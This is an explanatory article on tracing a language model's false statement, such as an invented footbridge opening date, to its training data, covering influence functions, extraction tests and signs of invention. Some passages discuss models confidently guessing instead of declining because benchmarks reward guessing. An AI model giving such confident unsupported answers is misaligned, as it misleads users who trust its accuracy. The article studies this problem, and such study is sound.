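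Some published tests of whether a model was trained on a text looked more accurate than they were. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite research that found a mismatch in existing benchmarks between the texts the model had been trained on and those it hadn't. For example, if all the training texts were older, a test could score well by detecting a text's date. Another study they cite argues that the line between the two groups is blurry because new documents repeat so much of the old ones.

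Suppose a test flags 15% of the documents in a model's training text and 5% of those outside it (these numbers are invented). A flag then triples the odds that a document was in the training text. If the investigator thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the guidebook was in the training text, a flag would raise the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25%. This would not be enough to attribute the date to the guidebook.

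The method works better on large collections, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. It might show that a developer probably used a publisher's whole website, but someone investigating a single false claim usually needs to know about one page.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-known attempt to trace a false phrase to training text concerns the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy". According to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers scientific misconduct, a Russian chemist noticed the term in a paper and posted about it in November 2022. By early 2025, nearly two dozen articles contained it or a close variant. Most of those that the software engineer Alexander Magazinov found had authors from Iran.

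Magazinov suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. The word "vegetative" was in the left column, opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that read straight across the page would have joined them. An AI model might then have learned the phrase and put it into new papers. Readers of the Retraction Watch article suggested instead that the phrase could be a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, because the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by one dot.

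In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) found that faulty scans of two papers from the 1950s had created the phrase, and that it appeared again in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently through mistranslation.

To find out whether AI models had learned the phrase, they gave several models snippets of the 1950s papers and looked at how each one continued:

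| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 and BERT | Did not produce the phrase |
| GPT-3 | Consistently produced it |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | Still produced it |

In one test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase.

GPT-3 produced the phrase and GPT-2 did not, so Snoswell and colleagues looked for training data that only GPT-3 had. GPT-2 had learned from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 listed Common Crawl among its sources, and the researchers named it as the most likely origin. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* points out that they could do this only because OpenAI had published the list.

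The evidence that GPT-3's training data included the phrase is fairly strong. Three words would normally be far too few for an extraction test, but a sensible writer would almost never put these three together. A control would strengthen the evidence by testing whether GPT-3 also produces nonsense from snippets of other two-column articles that were not online when OpenAI trained it. Snoswell and colleagues do not report such a test.

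The case for Common Crawl is weaker. GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorize more, so GPT-2 might have failed to memorize the phrase even if its training data included it. BERT is a poor comparison because its developers trained it to fill in missing words, not to continue a text. OpenAI had also added books and Wikipedia to GPT-3's training data, so Common Crawl was not the only new source. The next step would be to search for the phrase in the parts of the archive that OpenAI used, but Snoswell and colleagues say that most researchers outside large technology companies don't have the computing resources to work with the archive, which holds millions of gigabytes.

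The results for later models are even weaker evidence of the source. By the time companies trained GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the phrase had also appeared in several published papers. Models trained since 2025 may have learned it from articles about the mistake.

The test also doesn't show how the phrase got into the scientific papers. The papers from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3, so it can't have written them. Snoswell and colleagues proposed AI as the reason the phrase became more common in the 2020s. This is plausible, but more authors could also have made the same translation error.

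### From a passage to an answer

Searches and extraction tests start from passages, but the investigator wants to explain an answer. A model can learn to give 1931 as the footbridge's opening date without being able to reproduce any passage that contains the date. The training text may have given the date in twenty different wordings, none of which the model memorized.

The training text may not contain the error at all. The retraining experiments with OLMo 2 suggested that a model can get a fact right without a passage that states it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who think that models do this by using related facts or guessing a common answer. It also cites work that found models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact that connects them. If many pages mention the Wexmoor footbridge and say that work began in 1931,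 a model could link the bridge to that year and give it as the opening date. A search for the false claim would find nothing, because every page would be correct.

Conversely, the model may continue the guidebook's paragraph perfectly, including "opened in 1931", but only when given the 50 tokens that come before it, which the user never typed. If asked when the footbridge opened, the same model might answer 1934 from memory. In that case, the 1931 in the original answer probably came from the hobbyist's blog. A closed-book run with the user's own question would help check this.

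If the model answers 1931 without any documents, the guidebook is more likely to be the source, but the model may have learned the date from other pages. Gradient-based attribution tries to estimate, without retraining the model, whether it would still answer 1931 if the guidebook had not been in its training data.

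## Influence functions

The best-known gradient-based method is the influence function. It uses the existing model's weights and training text to estimate how removing one document, such as the old guidebook, would change the answer.

### The removal question as a formula

Training adjusts the model's weights, written together as θ, to make a number called the loss as small as possible. A language model's loss on a text is the negative log probability of its tokens, so the loss is low when the model finds the text likely. With n training examples, the trained weights minimize the average:

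(1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

To study the removal of one example z, such as the guidebook, researchers add a term ε × L(z, θ) to this average. When ε is zero, nothing changes. When ε is −1/n, the new term cancels the guidebook's share, which is the same as removing it. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. At the minimum, the loss has no slope in any direction. The list of slopes, one for each weight, is the gradient, ∇. The gradient of the whole expression is therefore zero at the trained weights, for any value of ε.
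2. A small change in ε tips this balance by an amount proportional to the guidebook's own gradient, ∇L(z). The weights then move until the total slope is zero again. They move a short way if the loss curves sharply and a long way if it is nearly flat. The Hessian, H, records this curvature, with one entry for every pair of weights. The balance condition is H × (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z).
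3. Removal means ε = −1/n, so the weights change by about (1/n) × H⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a query, q, gives the effect on the answer. Here the query is the user's question with "1931" as its answer.

The result is the influence score:

score(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

estimated rise in L(q) if z is removed = score / n

A positive score means the model would give 1931 a lower probability without the guidebook. If the estimated rise in loss is 0.7, the probability of 1931 would roughly halve, because e⁻⁰·⁷ is about 0.5. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a positive score marks an example that makes the query less likely.

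Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Grosse, Bae and colleagues first applied them to large language models, with up to about 50 billion parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

### A worked example with three numbers

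The smallest possible model has one weight, θ, and predicts θ for every number. Its training data are 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 5.

Removing the 9 changes θ from 5 to 3, the mean of 2 and 4, so the exact change is −2. The influence estimate uses the gradient of the loss on 9, which is θ − 9 = 5 − 9 = −4, and the curvature of the average loss, which is 1. The estimated change is therefore (1/3) × 1 × (−4), or about −1.33.

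The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all three examples. Removing the 9 also removes a third of the curvature, and dividing −1.33 by the remaining 2/3 gives the exact change, −2. For a mean of n numbers, the exact change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, which is 1.5 times for three numbers and about 1.001 times for a thousand. With billions of training documents, this particular error practically disappears.

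Now add a query. Suppose the question is how well the model predicts the number 8. The gradient of the query loss is 5 − 8 = −3, and each example gets a score:

| Example removed | Its gradient | Score | Estimated rise in query loss | Exact rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −9 | −3 | −3.375 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1.375 |
| 9 | −4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order, although the one for 9 is only half the true value. With language models, researchers mostly use the order. They rank the training documents by score and read the ones at the top.

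### Shortcuts for large models

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. The inverse also may not make sense, because developers stop training before the model reaches a minimum, so the loss can be flat or curve downward in some directions. Dividing by a curvature near zero gives an enormous score, and dividing by a negative curvature reverses the score's sign. The usual remedy, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain, is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant, called damping, to keep the curvature away from zero.

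Three approximations make the calculation affordable:

- **Gradient similarity** ignores curvature altogether. It compares the direction of the example's gradient with that of the query's gradient, after compressing both.
- **TrackStar** comes from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It divides each part of the gradient by its typical size and uses random projection to compress billions of numbers to 65,536. It then estimates a rough curvature from the compressed gradients, which plays down whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording "is located in the following country". Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length, so that long documents don't win just because their gradients are large.
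- **K-FAC** tries to approximate the curvature itself, one layer at a time. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 256 trillion entries. K-FAC replaces it with two matrices of 16 million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals that training sends back through it. This works if the two vary independently, which is only roughly true. EK-FAC, the version that Grosse and colleagues used, corrects part of the error with another pass over the data.

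The software still has to compute a gradient for every training document. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) report in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking all the pretraining data for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, for about 80 questions at a time. TrackStar compresses the gradients so that researchers can compute them once and reuse them for later questions. The stored gradients for 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

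The computation required also limits which models researchers can study. Grosse and colleagues traced answers written by an AI assistant, but calculated influence on smaller models that had only been pretrained. They point out that this method can show which texts helped make a response possible, but not why the finished assistant produced that response rather than another. They also found that influence patterns change with model size, so the results may not carry over to the assistant.

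### Comparison with keyword search

Ideally, the documents that influence functions rank highest for a factual answer would state the fact. Chang and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained on C4, a collection of web text. For 5,415 facts, they compared the influence method TrackStar with two search methods that don't use this model: Gecko, which searches by meaning, and BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

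| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability after one more training step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. For the last column, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. By this measure, TrackStar's passages had more than 2.5 times the effect of BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia, the sentences TrackStar retrieved had a larger effect than sentences known to state the fact.

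Chang and colleagues conclude that the texts that state a fact are often different from the texts that influence the model. The extra training step favors TrackStar as a test, though, because its effect depends on nearly the same product of gradients that TrackStar ranks by. It also measures what the finished model would learn from a passage, which may differ from what the model learned from it the first time. For example, a half-trained model might have learned the date 1931 from a guidebook and have nothing more to learn from it by the end of training.

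Some of the passages TrackStar picks are plausible influences even though they don't state the fact. For the answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have predicted an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. Other picks look like noise. For the answer that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage was an ad for a podcast about comics. The overlap between influential passages and passages that state the fact increased with larger models and longer training.

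Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on two of Cohere's Command R models. For each model, they took 40 factual questions and looked for the answer to each among the 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 35-billion-parameter one. The sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens of the training text, so it may not have included the documents that taught the models these facts. The larger model also got more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, which is similar to the footbridge question. Checking a single date with this method could require reading up to 500 documents.

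The answers often appeared in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese. An English keyword search could easily miss those documents, so influence functions may find sources that it can't.

The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 7.4% of arithmetic questions with the smaller model and for none with the larger one. These documents often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers. If the assistant gets the footbridge's age wrong because it subtracted incorrectly, there may be no document that states the wrong age.

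In a newer comparison, *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) tested how well several methods find the training examples that express a given counterfactual statement. Gradient similarity found 49% of them in its top 50 results, against 35% for BM25. But the methods searched only 5,473 examples, and Chang and colleagues found that the size of the pool matters a great deal. In their tests, TRAK, an older gradient method, scored 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per question, on a scale where 1 means that a correct result always comes first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001.

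### Retraining without the facts

None of these comparisons tested whether the model had learned the fact from the passages that state it. If it hadn't, an influence function should rank those passages low. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore removed the passages and retrained the model, which is the most direct test so far of influence functions on pretraining.

The researchers trained two models with GPT-2's design, one on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and the other on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and the researchers kept only the facts whose names appeared together at least ten times in the training text. This left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. A model had to choose the right answer from a list averaging about 32 options, and a fact counted as learned only if the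 model got it right in three different wordings.

For every fact that a model had learned, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted all the sentences that contained both names. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also deleted the sentences that contained only that name. They then trained a new model from the same starting weights:

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the full text | 18.8% | 20.5% |
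| Change after deletion | −3.7 points | −3.2 points |
| Facts that only the full model learned | 52 | 261 |
| Top-ten sentences that contain both names (best method) | 35% | 26% |

Accuracy fell by only three to four percentage points. This understates the effect of the deletions, because the new models also got some facts right that the old ones had got wrong. With Warsaw gone from the text, for example, a model no longer chose it over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The percentages imply that the full models had learned about 113 and 660 facts. But the new models still got well over half of these right in the Wikipedia experiment, and slightly over half in the other, although every sentence the filter could find had been removed. The filter may have missed unusual forms of a name, and a model can sometimes guess the answer from a list. Even so, the result agrees with the OLMo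 2 experiments by Nadkarni and colleagues, in which models still learned many facts without the obvious documents.

The researchers then tested influence functions on the 52 and 261 facts that a model had lost. These are the easiest cases, because the deleted sentences are known to have affected the model's answers. They mixed each fact's deleted sentences with 5 million others and, to focus on the fact itself, ranked them all by how much more each supported the right answer than a wrong one. For the footbridge, an investigator could likewise rank documents by their score for 1931 minus their score for 1934.

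At best, 35% of the top ten sentences on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia contained both names. These figures may overstate the share of relevant sentences, since a sentence can mention Paris and France without saying that Paris is the capital. They are still far better than chance. If 50 of the 5 million sentences were relevant to a fact, a random pick would find one of them once in 100,000 attempts.

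TrackStar did best on facts, K-FAC came close and gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25 scored lower than the best influence method in this test, but the scoring put it at a disadvantage. The right and wrong versions of a statement differ only in the answer, so after their scores are subtracted, BM25 is matching little more than that word. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences for the right answer alone.

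With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Some sentences stated the same relation with a different answer, such as the capital of another country.

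For the footbridge, a photo caption that reads "Wexmoor, 1931" might therefore rank above the guidebook, even if the photo shows a market stall. A page about another town's bridge could also rank highly. If the guidebook does come first, the investigator has good reason to read it, but not enough evidence to blame it. The model might have learned the date without the guidebook, just as the retrained models kept many of their facts. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

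The experiments were limited to small models and one training run for each version of the text. Larger models may rely more on passages that state the fact, as Chang and colleagues found. Influence functions also did better on grammar. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the construction in question.

### Objections to the theory

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, but large models never reach one. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the usual fixes, damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix, change what the score measures. It no longer predicts the effect of retraining the model from scratch. It is closer to an estimate of how the finished model would respond if the example counted for slightly more or less, while the model's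 weights and predictions stayed near their current values. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this response, not against retraining. A good match therefore shows that the approximation works, but not that the model would have answered differently if it had been trained without the guidebook.

Even with exact retraining, random seeds can hide the effect of removing a document. Two models trained on the same text can differ because they started from different random weights or read the documents in a different order. Suppose the probability of 1931 is 25% in one such model and 40% in another. If removing the guidebook lowers it by one percentage point, a single retrained model won't show that. The effect can then be determined only as an average over many training runs.

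The third problem is that adding up the influence scores of several documents doesn't give the effect of removing them all. In the example with 2, 4 and 9, removing both the 4 and the 9 lowers the mean from 5 to 2, a change of −3. The separate estimates are +0.33 and −1.33, which add up to −1. For a language model, the error could be much worse. If twenty pages give 1931 and any five would have been enough, the claim is overdetermined, and a perfect estimate of the effect of removing any one page would be about zero.

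Influence functions can still be useful for groups of training examples. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked the sentences in a Wikipedia collection by their influence on 15 points of grammar. They set aside the sentences that contained the construction being tested, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The drop was larger for all 15 points of grammar and with all five sets of starting weights, so random seeds don't explain the difference. Removing the sentences chosen for a different point of grammar lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

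Influence functions can thus pick out a large group of sentences that matter together. They may work better for grammar than for dates, because thousands of sentences can support one construction. Showing that 60,000 sentences matter is also far from showing that one guidebook does.

### Following the training run

Trajectory methods avoid the assumption that training has finished. They go back to the step at which the model read the guidebook and estimate how leaving it out of that step would have changed the weights. They then carry this change forward through every later step:

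effect ≈ η × ∇L(q)ᵀ × [(I − η_T₋₁ H_T₋₁) … (I − η_s₊₁ H_s₊₁)] × ∇L(z)

Here s is the step at which the model was trained on the guidebook, T is the end of training, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Each bracket shows how one later step shrinks or redirects the change, depending on the curvature H at that step. The calculation needs a detailed record of training, which usually only the developer has.

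In May 2026, Deng, Hu and colleagues tested the method in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by retraining models with one example left out of one step. They found that the formula assumes the simplest training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while developers nearly always use AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and carries over some movement from earlier steps. They derived a version of the formula for AdamW and measured how well each version ranked the examples, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect.

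| Model | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.08 to 0.72 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The ranges cover different learning rates, and the lowest rate always gave the best result. Accuracy also fell with more steps between the removed example and the end of training, because each step adds an error. Both findings count against using the method to trace a fact to pretraining, which is long. A guidebook from early in pretraining would be especially hard to trace. The language-model results come from short additional training, and the test left each example out of only one step, so they don't show how the method would perform on a full pretraining run.

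### Concepts instead of single answers

Another weakness of influence functions is that they respond to every word in a query, including those that aren't of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on the query with the activity of one direction in the model's hidden states that represents a concept such as "evil". The score then estimates how much each training example strengthens that concept.

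In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Standard influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while *Concept Influence* traced it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The researchers also fine-tuned models on mixtures of normal and harmful examples, removed the examples each method ranked highest and trained again. Removing the ones ranked highest by *Concept Influence* reduced the harmful behavior more. A much simpler version, which measures only how strongly each example activates the concept, was about 20 times as fast and often nearly as good, but sometimes failed when the training examples were very different from the test questions.

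This method probably wouldn't help with a date, since a model is unlikely to have a separate direction for "the Wexmoor footbridge opened in 1931". It might help explain why the model answered at all. An investigator could look for training examples that strengthen the "known name" features that Ferrando and colleagues found. Kowal and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and broad traits, so this remains a guess.

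### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

An influence score is supposed to predict how a model would change if a training example were given more or less weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on a behavior that matters for false claims, declining to answer when a question has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, selected the top and bottom 2.5%, and retrained the models with those examples either deleted or given double weight.

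The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was expected. But when the researchers kept the questions and replaced the answers with refusals, the models declined unanswerable questions much more often. Replacing refusals with confident answers made them decline less often. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect in both cases.

Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that influence functions find useful examples to change. That may be true, but it doesn't help to assign blame. The removal question is about deleting examples, and deletion did not reliably have the effect that the scores predicted. Rewriting an example teaches the model something new, so if the developer changed 1931 to 1934 in the guidebook and retrained the model, it might learn the right date from the guidebook even if it had learned the wrong one elsewhere.

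Dai and colleagues also deleted about 2.5% of the training text but got clear results, perhaps because they trained their models from scratch. Luo and colleagues started from pretrained models, which may already have learned when to decline.

### Tracing wrong answers

Most of these experiments concern true statements, but Chang and colleagues also took 1,592 questions that their model had answered wrongly and looked for the passages with the most influence on each wrong answer. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the answer. Many of these answers were actually correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the benchmark expected "comedian", and placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the benchmark expected Australia, although both countries have a Victoria Park.

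A much larger share of the passages only partly matched the question or the answer. Asked what language the word "Présent" is in, the model answered English. One of the top passages was a web page that repeatedly listed an entry as available only in English and a few other languages. Chang and colleagues think that the model often guesses when it has only partial information, and that these passages show what it based those guesses on.

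An investigator can rank the training text by its estimated influence on the false date. If a guidebook near the top says the footbridge opened in 1931, it is a plausible source, and the investigator can then search for other copies of the error by keyword. A top page that says work began in 1931 suggests that the model confused the start of work with the opening. If the top pages are about other towns and other bridges, the model may have guessed, but the ranking may also have missed the page the date came from.

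## Recognizing claims that no source supports

If no search turns up a source for 1931, the model may have made the date up, or the search may have missed the source. It is safer to conclude that the model made it up if there are also positive signs of invention, which are easier to interpret once the reader understands why models invent claims.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that pretraining would lead to false claims even if every training document were true. The argument has four steps:

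1. Pretraining teaches a model to give likely statements a high probability. Anyone can therefore use the model as a judge, by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a cutoff and false if it is below.
2. Some facts follow no pattern. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, no judge can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.
3. Producing valid statements is harder than judging them. The model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the judge's error rate on an even mix of valid and false statements.
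4. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text (singletons) indicates how many are missing from it. If one in five birthday mentions is about a person whose birthday appears nowhere else, roughly one in five further mentions would be about someone new. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed.

The result is a minimum error rate for a base model:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

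Here s is the share of singletons, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates above the cutoff and how often those answers really occur. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

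The bound holds with at least 99% probability, under strict conditions. The training text must contain no errors, and users must ask about the same subjects in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Each question must have one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers, and there must be only one way to write it.

Take birthdays, with s at 20%, m at 364 and δ at zero:

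| Training examples, N | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

With enough examples, the minimum approaches about 19.5%, which is s minus the small 2/m term. The singletons are used only to estimate how much the training text left out, so the model may have memorized them and made its errors on other facts.

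The main objection is that real facts are rarely so random. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that an earlier version of the theorem treats all statements missing from the training text as equally likely to be true. But a model trained on text about many footbridges can rule out 1650 and favor the years just after work began. Das and Srivastava keep the assumption of equal likelihood but show that the result depends on how much probability a model gives to statements it has not seen, and that calibration is not essential. A model that makes new statements will very probably make some false ones.

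Invented references are another problem for the theory. People usually mention a publication in several places, so few should be singletons, yet models often invent references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper published in *Nature*. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. The bound also gives a rate for a whole class of facts, so it can't show whether the model invented one particular date.

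### Tests that reward guessing

An assistant can avoid its base model's errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often guesses instead because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give no credit for declining to answer.

If a model has a 25% chance of being right about the footbridge, a guess earns 0.25 points on average under ordinary grading, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost one point, a guess would average 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points, and declining to answer would be better. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that models can adjust to it.

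This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly about incentives. The experiment in *Nature* tested which kind of scoring favors a more cautious model, not whether training a model under different scoring would make it invent fewer claims.

### Asking ten times

A model that has learned a date should usually give the same answer each time it is asked, while a model that is guessing may give different ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

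<br>

Semantic entropy turns this into a number. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and measure how spread out the groups are. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "It opened in 1931" and "The opening was in 1931" count as one group. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula for K answers in M groups:

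H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_M ln p_M)

Here each p is a group's share of the K answers. Suppose the investigator asks about the footbridge ten times, with retrieval off and an ordinary temperature setting:

| Year given | Answers | Share, p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| 1928 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 1936 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 1925 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The total is 1.28, on a scale from 0 for ten identical answers to ln 10, or 2.30, for ten different ones. This suggests that the model has no settled date and is choosing among plausible ones. Retrieval has to be off because the hobbyist's blog would make the answers agree even if the model had learned nothing about the bridge.

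How the answers group matters as well as their total entropy. If a model answers 1931 five times and 1934 five times, the entropy is 0.69, but the model may have learned each date from a different page.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a variation for a claim inside a long answer. The software takes 25 new answers to the same prompt, sorts them by whether they support, contradict or don't address the claim, and computes the entropy of those three groups. The entropy is zero whether all 25 answers support the claim or all 25 contradict it, so the counts themselves are worth reading.

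The *Nature* paper shows how much a simple consistency check can catch. Four models answered 4,326 questions from SimpleQA. Each model then answered twice, compared its two answers and declined if they disagreed. The error rates below follow from the published scores:

| Model | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check | Correct, single answer | Correct, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
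| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the errors, but for Claude it removed only a third. The remaining errors were mostly false answers that the model gave twice. It may have learned them from its training text, or it may make the same guess every time. The check also removed some correct answers, so inconsistency doesn't prove that a claim is false.

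### Errors despite knowing the answer

Repeated questions can also show whether the model could have given the right date. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors a model makes because it lacks the answer from errors it makes even though it can answer a similar prompt correctly.

In one study, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered each trivia question six times, once with the most likely answer and five times with random sampling. If none of the six answers was right, the study attributed the error to ignorance. If all six were right, it counted the model as knowing the answer. It left out questions that got both right and wrong answers.

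They then asked the known questions again with different text in front:

| Text before the question | Wrong answers to known questions |
|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual, with one example | 4% to 12% |
| A request written in the voice of an invented person | 4% to 13% |
| A story about a weak student, with typing errors | 4% to 14% |
| Three other questions with false answers | 11% to 24% |

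Even the instruction to be factual caused errors. Llama 3.1 8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with this instruction it answered "Arctic fox".

When the researchers added an instruction to be precise despite any problems in the text, the models corrected 9% to 51% of their errors on questions whose answers they knew, but only about 1% to 3% of those due to ignorance. A classifier using the models' hidden states distinguished correct answers, errors due to ignorance and errors made despite knowledge with about 50% to 70% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Different models made different errors, so the test has to use the model that gave the original answer.

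If the model answers 1934 six times when asked a plain question about the footbridge's date, that would mean it had learned the date. The investigator should then look in the original conversation for something that led to the answer 1931, such as an earlier mistake. If 1934 never appears, the model probably hadn't learned the date, but this doesn't show where 1931 came from.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) also consider how certain the model was. They note that when a model lacks the right answer, a confident error may be a falsehood it memorized or one it made up. Certainty therefore can't show where such an error came from. They also found many confident errors on questions the models could answer correctly.

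### Fixed form, changing details

An invented answer often has the right form but arbitrary details. Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different believable title and the wrong year. All three titles sounded like computer science dissertations but had little else in common.

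Disagreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement between runs of one model, because the models may have learned from different text. Agreement between models isn't conclusive either, because they often share training text and may have developed the same tendencies.

A more direct test is to ask the same question about footbridges in twenty invented towns. If the model gives a confident date for most of them, it can produce one without a source. If many of those dates are 1931, that year may be the model's default guess for a footbridge, which would explain why it gives 1931 for Wexmoor every time. If it gives other years for the invented towns, something it learned about Wexmoor probably influences its answer. The model may also decline to answer, perhaps because the invented names don't activate the "known name" features described earlier. In that case the test shows little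 about real towns.

### References that don't exist

References are easier to check than dates because a cited work either exists or doesn't. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to works that don't exist from references that give wrong details, such as a false year, for real works. It cites a benchmark of 13 models in which 14% to 95% of generated citations were false in one of these ways.

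In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Their software looked up each title in two large databases and found a match for 95.1%. It then set aside references that were probably not academic, such as news articles, and corrected titles it had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, it searched Google Scholar for the unmatched titles.

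Some references still had no match, including in papers from before ChatGPT, usually because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase over the earlier rate as invented. They estimate that the four collections they studied would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. The estimate includes a projection for the last months of the year and doesn't show which references were invented.

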